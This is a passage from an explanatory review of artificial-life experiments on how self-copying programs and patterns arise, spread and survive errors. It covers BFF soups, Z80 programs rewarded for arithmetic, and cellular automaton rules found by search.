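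The comparison in the first column favours random sampling, though, because every sampled program is new, while an interaction changes only about one byte in 100 at first, rising to one in 50 before a takeover. At one byte in 100, just over half of the 64-byte programs are unchanged after a round of mutation, so many tests repeat earlier ones. In the other two columns, bytes change at about the same rate as in the soup, which corrects for this.

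At these rates, the soup does better than it appears to in the first column. It needs 40 to 88 times fewer tests than uniform mutation, and 2 to 4 times fewer than mutation with the soup's own byte frequencies. Only the two recipes that people chose with knowledge of the language beat it. Knierim and colleagues conclude that the soup is no better than a simple random process at finding copiers. This is true if the random process can use a well-chosen distribution. Based on their figures, interaction also seems to give a modest advantage when the byte frequencies and amount of change are the same.

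### How many copiers a soup starts with

The uniform figure gives an estimate of how many copiers are in a soup before anything has run:

131,072 ÷ 29,000,000 ≈ 0.0045

About one starting soup in 220 would contain a copier. This agrees with the 2024 conclusion that copiers present from the start cannot explain most takeovers. Interaction need not explain them either, because a long run tests a great many altered programs beyond those in the starting soup.

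The estimate applies a density from one dialect of BFF to a soup that used another. The dialect that Knierim and colleagues mainly used has one copying instruction instead of two, and that instruction also advances the reading head, so a copying loop can be shorter. They report very similar results in several other dialects.

Even so, the two sets of experiments differ a good deal in speed. In a soup of 131,072 programs, 2.5 million interactions take about 38 epochs. If copiers had arisen that quickly in the 2024 experiments, and about one in five had survived, as with the planted copier, far more than three runs in 1,000 would have ended in a takeover within 128 epochs. Either copiers are much rarer in the 2024 dialect, or the first ones to appear are much more fragile. The ratios between search methods are therefore more likely to carry over than the counts.

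### Limiting how copied pieces merge

The strongest evidence for assembly had come from an experiment that interfered with it. Stellar Moments' *Blaise Agüera y Arcas* (2026), a summary of his talk at a 2025 artificial-life conference, reports that Agüera y Arcas traced which earlier copiers had contributed bytes to each new one. Whenever this family tree went deeper than a set limit, such as 24 levels, he cancelled the interaction and restored both programs. This affected only about one interaction in a thousand, yet no takeover occurred. The summary presents this as proof that merging is necessary.

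Knierim and colleagues tried the idea again with their detector running. They defined a merger as the copying of two or more neighbouring bytes that had never been copied together before. Suppose one program copies bytes A and B together, another copies C and D together, and a third later copies all four in one stretch. The last copy is a merger built on two earlier ones, so it sits one level deeper in the tree. A merger's width is the number of different parents that feed into it. The team set limits on depth or width and cancelled any interaction that exceeded them.

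The limits on copying prevented copiers from taking over, but copiers still appeared. A limit as low as 2 only slowed their arrival somewhat. Under a limit of 0, which forbids all copying, programs could change bytes only by adding or subtracting one, yet 40% of runs had produced a copier by 50 million epochs.

The earlier experiment had measured takeover and treated it as a sign of discovery. Since the limits act only by cancelling interactions, they must either have cancelled some of the copiers' reproduction or kept fragile early copiers from improving. Either effect would keep a soup looking random while copiers appeared and disappeared. Deep merging may still matter for how copiers spread or become more complex, but a first copier can appear in a soup without it.

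Knierim and colleagues still believe that recombination, the mixing of genetic material from different organisms, is a powerful force in biology. They no longer think that interaction in BFF models it effectively, and they regard finding a better model as an open problem. Other members of the team wrote *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* with Agüera y Arcas the same month. That paper attributes copying to the combination of random mutation and pairwise interaction.

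### Forth and SUBLEQ

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried languages in which copying is much easier or much harder than in BFF. One of these was Forth, whose programs keep their working values on a stack, a pile from which they normally take the top item first. In the version the team used, one instruction takes an address from the stack and copies the byte at that address to the position 64 bytes later. If the stack is empty, the instruction uses address zero. A program that starts with this instruction therefore copies the instruction itself onto the first byte of its partner.

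A one-byte copier needs only one correct byte, or 8 bits, and a random program has a 1 in 256 chance of starting with it. About 512 programs in a random soup of 131,072 would do so, so copiers are present from the start. Whole-tape copiers soon developed from these one-byte copiers, and almost all of 1,000 runs had a takeover within 1,000 epochs. Here, at least, larger copiers did build on a smaller one, which fits the assembly account.

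SUBLEQ's single instruction reads three numbers, a, b and c, subtracts the value stored at b from the value stored at a, and jumps to c if the result is zero or less. Otherwise it moves on to the next three numbers. The shortest copier that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues wrote in SUBLEQ takes 60 bytes. They then designed a variant with four numbers per instruction and wrote a 25-byte copier in it. Copiers planted in the soup spread quickly in both languages and often took over, but no copier arose from random programs in billions of executions.

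If every byte of those two copiers had to be exactly right, they would need 480 and 200 bits. The true figures are probably lower, since the same calculation gives 70 bits for Avida's 15-instruction ancestor, while the measured density of self-copiers at that length corresponds to 24 bits. But testing a few billion programs can be expected to find only copiers that need about 32 bits or fewer. The SUBLEQ soups also stayed almost uniformly random, so interaction was not making useful bytes more common in them, although it does in BFF.

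Agüera y Arcas and colleagues think the length of the shortest copier matters a great deal but is not the only factor. Another of their Forth experiments supports this view. They put all the code on a single tape of 65,536 bytes, with no separate programs, and adapted the same instructions to it in two ways. Neither version produced a copier, although a hand-written copier filled the tape when they inserted it. A different set of Forth instructions produced robust copiers on the long tape, generally after about 180 billion instructions had run.

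## How copying spreads, survives errors and changes under selection

The first copier in a soup is a single program among 131,072, and it may never spread. For example, when Knierim and colleagues cancelled interactions that merged copied pieces, copiers still appeared but did not take over. Whether a copier spreads depends on how fast it multiplies and on how often other programs, mutations or its own copying errors destroy it.

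### From one copier to a takeover

If every copier made one copy per epoch, their number would double each epoch, and 17 doublings would fill a soup of 131,072 programs. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues report that when any two programs can meet, a copier typically takes over at least half of a soup of n programs in about log n steps. A soup twice as large therefore needs only one more doubling, but this scaling doesn't determine how many epochs a doubling takes. In the BFF soup it takes more than one, because a copier copies itself only when it is on the left.

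Growth also slows as copiers become common, since more of their meetings are with one another and change nothing. If x is the fraction of programs that are copiers, and r is their growth per epoch while they are rare, then

change in x per epoch ≈ r × x × (1 − x)

The copiers' share of the soup follows an S-shaped curve over time, rising fastest when they make up half the soup. A takeover looks more sudden than it is because the copiers are too few to notice at first.

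Copiers take over more slowly on a grid than in a fully mixed soup. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues arranged 32,400 programs in 240 columns and 135 rows, and let each one interact only with programs up to two squares away in each direction. Copiers still arose and took over, but the time they needed was proportional to the length of the grid's sides, which is √n for a square grid of n programs. A copier in the middle of a patch is surrounded by other copiers, so only those at the edge can overwrite anything new, and the edge can advance by at most two squares per epoch. A copier that starts in the centre therefore needs at least 60 epochs to reach the far ends, 120 squares away, whereas 15 doublings would fill a mixed soup of the same size. If each side of a square grid is ten times longer, a takeover takes ten times as long, but the same hundredfold increase in programs adds fewer than seven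 doublings in a mixed soup.

Chu and Adami, in *Propagation of Information in Populations of Self-Replicating Code*, measured how fast such an edge moves. They used sanda, a variant of Avida in which each program places its offspring on one of the eight neighbouring squares. They filled a grid with one kind of copier, added a single copier of a faster kind, and watched a roughly circular wave spread outwards. If the newcomer makes f copies per unit of time and the residents make g, the predicted speed in squares is

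v = √(1.5 × f × (f − g))

A newcomer that copies itself twice as fast as the residents should advance by about 0.87 squares in the time it takes to make one copy. The measured speeds agreed well with the prediction, which had no adjustable constants. If the two kinds copy equally fast, the predicted speed is zero. The newcomer's descendants drift at random, and no wave forms.

### Why most new copiers disappear

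The palindromic copier took over in only 22% of the soups in which Agüera y Arcas and colleagues planted it. A simple model relates this figure to the outcome of a single meeting. Suppose a single copier is equally likely to be on the left or the right when it meets a partner. If it is on the left, it always makes a copy. If it is on the right, the partner destroys it with probability d and otherwise leaves it unchanged. After one epoch there are two copiers with probability 1/2, one with probability (1 − d)/2 and none with probability d/2.

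Let q be the probability that a line descended from one copier eventually dies out. Two copiers both have to fail, which has probability q², so

q = ½q² + ½(1 − d)q + ½d

The equation has two solutions, q = 1 and q = d, and the smaller one is the probability that a lone copier's line dies out. This probability therefore equals the chance that a partner on the left destroys the copier. If the planted copier fitted this model, its partners destroyed it about 78% of the time when they ran first.

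Bad luck matters mostly at the beginning. With ten copiers present, all ten lines have to fail, which has a probability of 0.78 to the tenth power, or about 8%. In the model, each copier becomes 1.11 copiers on average after one epoch. At 11% growth per epoch, a surviving line would need roughly 100 epochs to fill half the soup, which fits within the 128 epochs of the planted runs. The real rate probably varies, because the other programs in the soup change too.

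The rule for choosing which program to overwrite also affects these losses. In sanda, when each new program replaced a randomly chosen neighbour, half of all programs disappeared before producing any offspring. When it replaced the oldest neighbour instead, most programs produced exactly one offspring. Chu and Adami estimate that random replacement halves the effective rate of copying, even though the programs are the same.

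### The error threshold

Errors can eliminate a copier even after it has become common. *Bifurcations and Phase Transitions in the Origins of Life* (2025) derives the limit on these errors from Manfred Eigen and Peter Schuster's model of molecules that copy themselves inaccurately.

Take a copier with L symbols, and let u be the probability of an error in each symbol. The probability that a whole copy is correct is

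Q = (1 − u)^L

Suppose that the copier makes s copies for every copy that a rival makes, and that any error turns a copy into a rival. Ignore the rare errors that turn a rival back into the original. If the copier makes up a fraction x of one generation, it produces sx copies, of which sQx are correct, while the rivals produce 1 − x. Its fraction of the next generation is

x′ = sQx / (sx + 1 − x)

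When the copier is rare, the denominator is close to 1, and its fraction is multiplied by about sQ each generation. It therefore persists only if

s(1 − u)^L > 1

Above this threshold, the copier's fraction settles at (sQ − 1)/(s − 1). Below it, the copier disappears even though it reproduces faster than every rival, because errors turn its copies into rivals faster than its extra speed can replace them.

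For a 64-byte program at the soup's usual mutation rate of 0.024% per byte, Q is 0.99976 to the power of 64, or 0.985. About 98.5% of copies are free of errors, so an advantage of 1.6% is enough. A copier that is twice as fast as its rivals would settle at 97% of the population, and one that is 10% faster at 83%. Higher error rates are far more demanding:

| Error rate per byte | Error-free copies of 64 bytes | Advantage needed |
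|---|---|---|
| 0.024% | 98.5% | 1.02 times |
| 0.1% | 93.8% | 1.07 times |
| 1% | 52.6% | 1.9 times |
| 5% | 3.8% | 27 times |

The highest tolerable error rate per symbol is roughly ln(s)/L, where s is the copier's advantage and L is its length, so a copier that is twice as long has to halve its error rate. At an error rate of 0.024%, a copier with a twofold advantage could be about 2,900 bytes long. The 2025 review reports that RNA viruses with longer genomes have lower mutation rates, as predicted.

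The formula is too strict for most BFF copiers, because it counts every changed byte as fatal. The palindromic copier has 16 instructions and 48 idle bytes, and a change to an idle byte does no harm. The probability that all 16 instructions remain unchanged is 99.6%. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also judged that their soups were far below the theoretical limit, since most copiers can be very small. But the soup is harsher than the model in one respect, because every program can mutate in every epoch, whether or not it runs. A copier that waits several epochs between copies therefore accumulates more mutations.

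The formula also assumes that rivals can copy themselves. In a young soup they can't, so s has no finite value. The danger at that stage is extinction, which *Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005) distinguishes from crossing an error threshold. A population that crosses an error threshold loses its favoured type but survives as other types, whereas at an extinction threshold lethal mutations eliminate the whole population.

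The simple model gives a rough extinction threshold for the planted copier. Each copier must leave more than one working copier per epoch on average, so 1.11 × (1 − u)^16 must exceed 1. This holds for mutation rates up to about 0.65% per byte, 27 times the usual rate. In sanda, errors changed the offspring but left the parent intact, so Chu and Adami found no fixed cutoff, and programs could spread until almost none of their copies were correct.

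The mutation rate also affects which of two working copiers wins. Suppose one needs 40 particular bytes to work and copies itself 20% faster than another that needs only four. At a mutation rate of 0.024%, the faster one wins easily. At 1%, it loses because only 67% of its copies work, against 96% of its rival's. Biologists call this effect "survival of the flattest". Using a simplified model, Tejero, Marín and Montero (2011) found in *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* that crossing the error threshold resembles the selection of a more robust type.

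Longer copiers are sometimes more robust than short ones. On the long Forth tape, where a run begins at a random position, the first copiers appeared within seconds but filled only their own neighbourhoods before mutations stopped them. The copiers that later took over usually had a long idle stretch in front of a short copying loop. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues think the idle stretch helps because a run that starts partway through the loop usually ends in an error. A run that starts in the idle stretch reaches the loop safely, but fewer copies fit on the tape because each one is longer.

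### Tierra and Avida

Tierra and Avida began with hand-written programs that copied themselves, so they show what selection does once copying exists. The programs in Thomas Ray's Tierra, from the early 1990s, had no task to perform and competed for memory and processor time. A shorter program could finish a copy sooner, so selection favoured shorter programs, as it favours shorter RNA molecules in a test tube.

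Some programs became shorter by losing their copying code. These parasites reproduced by running a neighbour's copying code. A parasite still passes its own features to its offspring, but it cannot replace all of its hosts without losing its means of reproduction. A shorter program that keeps all of its own copying code doesn't have this limit.

Avida, which followed in 1993, added a reward for computation. Programs that carried out certain calculations received more running time, so they could copy themselves sooner. *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* describes selection in Avida as implicit because faster copiers have a better chance of leaving offspring. Avida showed that a population of copiers can evolve to do other things as well, but it could not show whether rewarding those things would help copying to arise.

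### Random programs rewarded for arithmetic

In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Francesco Cicala and colleagues started with random programs instead of a hand-written ancestor. Each program was 32 bytes long and ran on a software simulation of the Z80, a real 8-bit processor. The 524,288 programs were divided into 32 groups, each on its own grid of 128 by 128 squares. Each group had its own polynomial to compute. Eighteen were linear, such as 2n, ten were quadratic, such as n² + n, and four were cubic. The Z80 has no multiplication instruction, so programs have to compute all but the simplest polynomials by repeated addition.

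An epoch proceeded as follows:

1. Each program had a 1 in 64 chance that one of its bytes, chosen at random, would receive a new random value.
2. The computer drew pairs of programs. In 95% of cases the partner was an immediate neighbour, and in the rest it could come from any group.
3. It tested the first program of each pair alone. One register, a small store inside the processor, held a number n from 0 to 15, and the program had up to 512 instructions to leave the value of the polynomial in another register. It had to succeed with three different values of n.
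4. If the program failed the test, the pair interacted with probability 0.3. If it passed, the probability rose to 1, minus a charge for running time.
5. To interact, the two programs joined into one 64-byte tape with the tested program on the left. The tape ran for up to 512 instructions, and the two halves returned to their squares.

A program that passes the test gets more chances to run beside a partner, but it gains descendants only if its own code copies it into the partner's memory. If a program solves its polynomial but cannot copy itself, a copier will eventually overwrite it. The reward therefore mainly helps programs that can already copy themselves.

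The lineages that came to dominate usually both copied themselves and solved their polynomials. Cicala and colleagues counted a polynomial as solved only when at least 10% of the programs in its group gave the right answer for all 16 inputs, so a few programs succeeding by chance were not enough.

### How compact copiers replaced long ones

Two main kinds of copier dominated the population in turn, and a third appeared when the researchers disabled some of the processor's instructions.

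| Copier | Bytes needed | How it copies |
|---|---|---|
| Load–Push | all 32 | writes two bytes at a time, without a loop |
| LDD | 11 | copies one byte at a time in a loop |
| LDIR | 4 | copies the whole program with one repeating instruction |

Load–Push copiers appeared first. The simplest consists of the hexadecimal bytes 01 and C5 repeated 16 times. The processor reads 01 as an instruction to load the next two bytes, C5 and 01, into a register, and C5 as an instruction to push the register's contents onto the stack. The stack starts at the far end of the partner's memory and grows backwards, so each push writes another piece of the pattern there. This works only if the pattern fills the tape, which leaves no room for arithmetic. As Load–Push copiers spread, they overwrote programs that had solved their polynomials, and the number of solved tasks fell.

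LDIR copiers use the Z80 instruction LDIR, which copies a given number of bytes from one memory address to another. The simulated processor starts with the read address at the program's first byte and the byte count at zero, which LDIR treats as 65,536. A program therefore only has to set the write address to 32, where its partner begins, and execute LDIR. The copying wraps around the 64-byte tape repeatedly without doing damage.

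It also uses up all 512 instructions, so a program that also does arithmetic must set a smaller count. One evolved program copies itself and computes n + 1 in nine bytes. It uses its own first byte as the partner's address, sets the count to nine and copies those nine bytes across. It then adds one to the input, puts the result in the output register and stops, after 15 steps in all. Because the processor does most of the copying, LDIR copiers are nearer to the trivial end of the scale than BFF copiers that have to build their own loop.

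Cicala and colleagues compared 100 runs that included the arithmetic test with 100 that didn't. LDIR copiers replaced Load–Push copiers in both sets, but much faster with the test. In the runs with the test, LDIR always spread before the number of solved tasks grew.

LDIR copiers can win without a reward because they withstand mutation better. The team put copiers through one, four or eight rounds of changing one random byte and running the program, then checked whether they still copied all 32 of their bytes. LDIR copiers did so most often, followed by LDD and then Load–Push. This is probably because an LDIR copier has only four working bytes, which a random change misses seven times out of eight, while any change hits part of a Load–Push copier's pattern. Mutation affects 1.6% of programs per epoch, so if nearly every hit damages a Load–Push copier, LDIR's advantage from robustness alone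 is only about 1.4% per epoch. When there is a reward, passing its test more than triples a program's chance of interacting once the computer has drawn it, and only a compact copier has room for the code to pass.

Removing the test removed the reward but also increased the number of interactions. Every pair interacted in the runs without a test, whereas in the tested runs pairs interacted only 30% of the time if the first program failed. Too few interactions therefore cannot explain why the change was slower without the test. A cleaner comparison would have kept the number of interactions the same and assigned the extra ones at random.

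Even so, the comparison shows that copiers also arose without the reward, as they had in earlier experiments by Agüera y Arcas and colleagues on a grid of 16-byte Z80 programs with no task. In that grid, stack-based copiers spread first, and copiers that used LDIR or its reversed version, LDDR, usually replaced them. The first copiers in both experiments are best described as emerging spontaneously, even in the runs that rewarded arithmetic. The reward affected which kind of copier came to dominate, and how soon.

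The effect was greatest when Cicala and colleagues disabled LDIR and its close relatives, leaving only LDD. LDD copies a single byte, so a program needs a loop to copy itself with it. With the arithmetic test, LDD copiers consistently replaced Load–Push copiers, though much more slowly than LDIR copiers had. Without the test, they had still not fully replaced them after ten million epochs. This is the experiment's strongest evidence for by-product emergence, because rewarding arithmetic brought about a more elaborate way of copying that otherwise failed to take over in the time available. LDD copiers might still take over without a reward if given more time.

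### The cost of running time

The charge for running time reduces the chance of interaction for programs that pass the test:

probability of interaction = 1 − C × k/512

Here k is the average number of instructions the program runs during the test, and C sets the size of the penalty. When C is 0.3, its usual value, the 15-step program for n + 1 interacts with probability 0.99, and a program that never stops interacts with probability 0.7. If C is 0.7, a correct program that never stops has no advantage over one that fails.

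Cicala and colleagues ran 100 simulations at each of eight values of the penalty C, from 0 to 0.7. Higher penalties did not change how readily solutions emerged, but the programs ran for fewer steps, mainly because they stopped as soon as they reached the answer.

In a minority of runs, programs also behaved differently during the test and during an interaction. The input register is nonzero in 15 of 16 tests but always zero during an interaction, and some programs stopped early only when it was nonzero. Others skipped the copying during a test, when the partner's half of the tape is discarded anyway, and saved between 32 and 46 steps. In two of these programs, the processor read the two bytes of the LDIR instruction as another instruction's address during a test. During an interaction, a jump landed at a slightly different position, so the processor read the same bytes as LDIR and copied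 the program.

The charge applied only to the test, not to interactions. It still changed how the copying code was arranged, because the same 32 bytes had to work in both.

### Why isolated groups failed at hard tasks

Cicala and colleagues compared rates of program exchange between groups, with 200 runs at each rate they tested statistically. Groups that exchanged no programs solved only linear polynomials. Choosing 5% of partners from the whole population gave the best results, while choosing 50% impaired progress on the harder tasks.

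Giving each task more programs did not solve the problem. In another set of runs, all 524,288 programs worked on the same polynomial, 32 times as many per task as before. These isolated populations solved at most 15 of the 32 polynomials, all among the simplest. Scoring answers by how close they were, instead of pass or fail, made no significant difference.

A program for a quadratic is hard to reach by mutation because half-built versions usually give no better answers than none. It needs a loop that adds a number repeatedly and a counter that stops the loop at the right time. Rewarding close answers doesn't help much, because a program can produce numbers near the right ones without any of the necessary loop. A program from another group may already have working parts and the code to copy itself, so if it lands in a group with a harder polynomial, fewer changes have to arise by mutation.

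Cicala and colleagues traced these routes by labelling each program lineage with the solved group from which it had most recently received material. The labels don't prove that the useful code came from that group, so the researchers tested one common route directly. They gave the whole population one polynomial at a time and moved on once a program had solved it. A sequence based on the labels, beginning with 2n, n² + n and 2n² + n, worked markedly better on quadratics and cubics than the more obvious n, n² and n³.

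The Z80 code suggests one reason. One evolved program computed n² + n in eight bytes by adding n to a total n + 1 times in a loop. A similar program for n² took nine bytes, even though that polynomial looks simpler, because it needed a subtraction at the end.

Self-copying made the arithmetic tasks harder to solve. In a final comparison, the computer overwrote the second program of each interacting pair with an exact copy of the first, so programs no longer needed any copying code. Over 2,000 runs of each version, both solved the linear polynomials in the large majority of runs. On quadratics, the average success rate was above 96% when the computer did the copying and about 50–60% when programs had to copy themselves. On cubics, the rates were 21–31% and 4–7%. Programs that copied themselves reached their solutions by more varied routes at every mutation rate tested, but this variety did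 not make up for the space and accuracy they lost by copying themselves.

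## Cellular automaton rules, found by search, under which patterns copy themselves

In the soups of programs, the language stayed fixed while the programs changed. With a cellular automaton, a researcher can instead keep the pattern fixed and change the grid's rule until the pattern copies itself.

Conway's Game of Life, the best-known cellular automaton, has a simple rule. Each cell is live or dead, and its neighbours are the eight cells around it. A dead cell becomes live if exactly three of its neighbours are live. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and otherwise dies. One update turns a row of three live cells into a column:

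```
. . . . .         . . . . .
. . . . .         . . # . .
. # # # .   -->   . . # . .
. . . . .         . . # . .
. . . . .         . . . . .
```

The middle cell has two live neighbours and survives. The cells at either end have only one and die, while the cells directly above and below the middle have three and become live. The next update restores the row.

A computer can store a rule like this as a table with one entry for each possible arrangement of a cell and its neighbours. Every cell on the grid uses the same table, so changing one entry changes the rule for all of them. If each cell has two states, a cell and its eight neighbours have 512 possible arrangements, so there are 2^512 possible tables, or about 10^154. An evolutionary algorithm can alter the entries, run the grid under each new table and keep the tables that score best.

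### A search scored on copying

In *Automatic Discovery of Self-Replicating Structures in Cellular Automata*, Lohn and Reggia (1997) searched for rules under which a chosen pattern would replicate. Their patterns had two, three or four different components, such as an A beside a B with a C below the B. Each component could point in any of four directions, and a cell's next state depended on its own state and those of its four nearest neighbours.

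With three components, a cell has 13 possible states, including empty, and the full table needs 14,787 entries. Lohn and Reggia also tried a shorter table of 838 entries, in which the next state depended on which components were nearby but not on which way they pointed. Even the shorter table allows about 10^933 different rules.

The obvious score, the number of copies, is useless at the start of a search. Random rules produce no copies, so they all score zero and the algorithm has no reason to prefer one over another. Lohn and Reggia therefore gave partial credit. They ran each rule for 15 updates and combined three measures, each between 0 and 1:

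- **Growth (g).** At each update, a component type earns 1 if its numbers rose, 0.5 if they stayed the same and 0 if they fell. The measure is the average.
- **Relative position (p).** This is the extent to which components have the same neighbours, in the same positions, as in the original pattern.
- **Isolated copies (r).** If N is the largest number of complete copies present at once, each surrounded by empty cells, then r = 1/(1 + e^(4 − N)). One copy gives 0.05, four give 0.5 and seven give 0.95.

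In one successful run the total was

score = 0.05g + 0.75p + 0.20r

A second evolutionary algorithm had helped to choose the weights of the three measures. The growth measure rose fastest in the first few generations, even though it had the smallest weight, and the relative position measure then improved steadily. Isolated copies began to multiply only around generation 150, and their measure then rose quickly. When Lohn and Reggia scored rules on any one of the three measures alone, 100 runs produced no self-replicating patterns.

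Each run tested up to 200,000 rules. The table shows how many runs out of 100 succeeded.

| Components in the pattern | Short table | Full table |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 93 | 49 |
| 3 | 22 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 |

Comparable random searches found nothing, so selection was clearly responsible for the larger numbers of successes. By Lohn and Reggia's statistical test, a result needs at least five successes to be distinguishable from zero, which leaves the four-component results uncertain. They also had to inspect the best rule from each run by eye, since a rule could score well by producing a trivial pattern or because of a gap in the scoring.

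The score did not specify how a pattern should copy itself, or whether it should move or turn. Under one of the rules, a three-component pattern travels down the grid and leaves rotated copies behind it. The first copy separates after five updates and the second after six, and each then moves in a straight line, making copies of its own. Under another rule, a pattern releases a copy every four updates, and there are no spare components for much of the colony's growth. The moving patterns collide and leave disorganised debris, some of which reassembles into new copies, whereas colonies of hand-designed loops usually fill up with inactive loops.

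Later work extended the method to much larger patterns, of 50 components or more. *Computational Discovery of Instructionless Self-Replicating Structures in Cellular Automata* describes a genetic programming system that takes a fairly arbitrary pattern and generates rules that make it replicate. Unlike Langton's loop, the resulting patterns had no identifiable sequence of instructions and no construction arm.

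### Copiers that form under a designed rule

Chou and Reggia (1997), in *Emergence of self-replicating structures in a cellular automata space*, wrote the rule themselves and used a random starting state. Reggia, Lohn and Chou (1998), in *Self-Replicating Structures*, explain how the rule works. The grid starts with scattered loose components. A rule modelled on the Game of Life keeps them appearing and disappearing until, by chance, four of them form a particular two-by-two loop. Each of the four cells has the other three among its neighbours, so all four can switch at the same update from the rules for loose components to the rules for loops. The loop then copies itself much as Langton's does.

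In one small example, the right arrangement appeared after eight updates, and there were four loops by update 51. Loops that collide dissolve into loose components and usually leave a marker. If a loop meets a marker at the right stage of copying, it gains an extra instruction and produces a larger offspring, which then makes copies of its own size. On a 40-by-40 grid, loops grew from two cells across to ten before the large ones destroyed one another and small ones took over again.

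Loops appeared in 80 of 81 runs, across four grid sizes and a wide range of starting densities. They emerged spontaneously, since nothing rewarded copying, but Chou and Reggia had written the copying procedure into the rule, along with the means of recognising the first loop. The results therefore show how reliably random stirring produces a four-cell arrangement, but give little evidence about how a copying procedure could arise.

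Barricelli also built copying into the rule for his populations of numbers. In one version, a number n in square a goes to square a + n at the next step. If that square already held a number m, n also goes to square a + m, and so on until it reaches an empty square or one it has already reached. The original does not stay in square a, so a lone number moves without multiplying. If two different numbers arrive in the same square, the simplest version of the rule erases both.

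One of Barricelli's patterns consists of 5, −3, 1, −3, an empty square, −3 and 1. Applying the rule twice gives:

```
Start    .  .  .  .  .  .  5 -3  1 -3  . -3  1  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
Step 1   .  .  .  5 -3  1 -3  . -3  1  .  5 -3  1 -3  .  .  .  .  .
Step 2   5 -3  1 -3  . -3  1  .  5 -3  1 -3  . -3  1  .  5  .  . -3
```

The 5 goes five squares to the right, where it meets a −3, so a second 5 goes three squares to the left. By the second step there are two complete copies of the pattern and the beginnings of a third. The rule copies individual numbers, but they replicate only because the other numbers in the pattern are in the right places.

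Barricelli ran his patterns on a row of up to 512 squares for up to 5,000 steps, and reported that they could repair damage, exchange parts and live as parasites on one another. Under a single rule, one simple pattern usually took over and the whole row settled into a repeating cycle. Using different rules in different parts of the row kept the patterns changing for longer. Barricelli later had competing patterns play a simple game, using their numbers to encode strategies, and let the winner reproduce. He reported that their play improved. This is an early example of selection for a task among patterns that already multiplied.

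*Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* reran Barricelli's system in 2026 and built the two-dimensional version he had only speculated about. In both, sparse random numbers soon organised themselves into dense, repeating patterns. The paper counted occupied squares and measured the information in each row, but did not track individual patterns. It proposed testing self-repair by having a stray number hit an established pattern, but did not report survival rates. The reruns therefore support Barricelli's account of how order appears, but his claims about repair and parasitism still rest mainly on his own observations.

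### Copying found in searches for something else

In *Search of Complex Binary Cellular Automata Using Behavioral Metrics*, López-González and Rueda-Toicen (2014) looked for rules that behave like the Game of Life. They wrote each rule as a logical formula and used its operations to classify what happens to a cell as growth, decrease, chaos or stability. They then measured the share of each across all 512 entries of the rule's table and in runs from random starting states. For the Game of Life, chaos accounts for 68% of the table, but decrease accounts for 75% of what happens in a run.

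An evolutionary algorithm favoured rules whose percentages were close to Life's. It generated about 10,000 rules, and López-González and Rueda-Toicen inspected the closest 1,000 by eye. About 300 had moving, oscillating or otherwise complex patterns, including one rule under which a pattern copied itself after 91 updates.

This is by-product emergence, since the score rewarded resemblance to Life, not copying, but it is a weak case. The self-replicating rule was further from Life than several of the other complex rules López-González and Rueda-Toicen describe, so closeness to Life explains the copying poorly. They did not inspect a comparable sample of random rules, among which self-replication might have been just as common. The pattern and its copy were still there at update 307, but the paper does not report a growing number of copies, which Moore's criterion would require.

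A search can also reward copying without having it as a goal. Cisneros, Sivic and Mikolov (2019), in *Evolving Structures in Complex Systems*, proposed comparing a grid at two times by compressing both states together. If the same structures occur in both, the combined file is smaller than the total for the two states compressed separately. They point out that replicating patterns reduce the combined size, as do patterns that merely persist or move. A search that uses this measure would therefore give some credit for replication.

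*Self-Replicating Hierarchical Structures Emerge in a Binary Cellular Automaton* (Yang, 2023) describes the "Outlier", a rule under which patterns copy themselves. Like Life, it has two states and eight neighbours. Yang was searching for rules that would keep producing new and more complex behaviour, not for self-replication. Earlier ways of scoring rules had favoured surprising but simple behaviour, so he switched to novelty search, which rewards a rule for producing grids unlike those of the rules already tested. The algorithm flagged the Outlier as unusual enough to inspect.

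To find out how copying starts, Yang placed each of the 140 possible three-by-three clusters, counting rotated versions as one, alone on an empty grid. All but two died out, and one of those two turns into the other after two updates. That other cluster keeps changing shape and throws off more clusters. After 143 updates it reappears elsewhere, rotated by 90 degrees.

The rule is deterministic and treats all four directions alike, so a cluster that reappears with enough empty space around it repeats the same history. It produces further clusters, including more copies of itself, until the area becomes crowded and collisions interrupt the cycle. By then, about ten clusters have formed a larger structure, a "formation", which moves slowly across the grid and leaves a new formation behind it every 1,556 updates. The formations line the edges of an expanding, roughly rectangular region with a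 disorderly interior.

Formations also arise from sparse random starting states. On a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 cells, they are likely only if between 2% and 15% of cells are live at the start. Below 2%, everything usually dies out, and above 15%, clusters collide too often and the grid becomes permanently disordered. Formations never appear on grids smaller than 512 by 512. About half of a formation's clusters can regrow the whole formation when placed alone on an empty grid, but a formation breaks up if it collides with something outside its territory.

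Self-replication was not a goal of Yang's search, so the Outlier is a better-documented case of self-replication emerging as a by-product than the Life-like rule. But it was the only rule with replicating formations among the few hundred thousand he examined, and one success is not enough to tell whether rewarding novelty made copying more likely. Yang also changed the rule's table one entry at a time, and every change stopped replicating formations from appearing. A search that improved copying gradually would therefore have had no intermediate versions to select among the rules that differ from the Outlier by one entry.

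### Universal computation without self-replication

Some cellular automata, such as the Game of Life, are computationally universal, meaning that with a suitable starting pattern they can carry out any computation a computer can. Cotler and colleagues prove that a universal automaton need not support self-replicating patterns, even though programs in any universal language can print their own source code.

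Their counterexample is a row of cells that works like the tape of a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer in which a "head" moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols. A single head can carry out any computation. The row may contain several heads, but the rule prevents them from communicating:

1. If two heads come close to each other, they halt.
2. A head that leaves a cell marks it with an arrow showing which way it went.
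3. A head that enters a cell marked by another head halts.

The arrows make the last step possible. Every arrow in a head's own trail points towards that head, so an arrow pointing away belongs to another head's trail. Each head therefore works in its own area, where it can write any text, including a full description of itself. But the description never becomes a working copy, because the head can't make a second head or pass the description to an existing one.

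The proof depends on what counts as self-replication. At a minimum, Cotler and colleagues require a pattern of limited size that changes over at least two updates and gives rise to any number of copies that each go through the same changes. Even the trivial modulo-two patterns seem to meet this definition, since widely spaced copies develop identically until they interfere with one another. Using such a weak definition makes the negative result stronger, because a grid that cannot meet it cannot meet a stricter one either.

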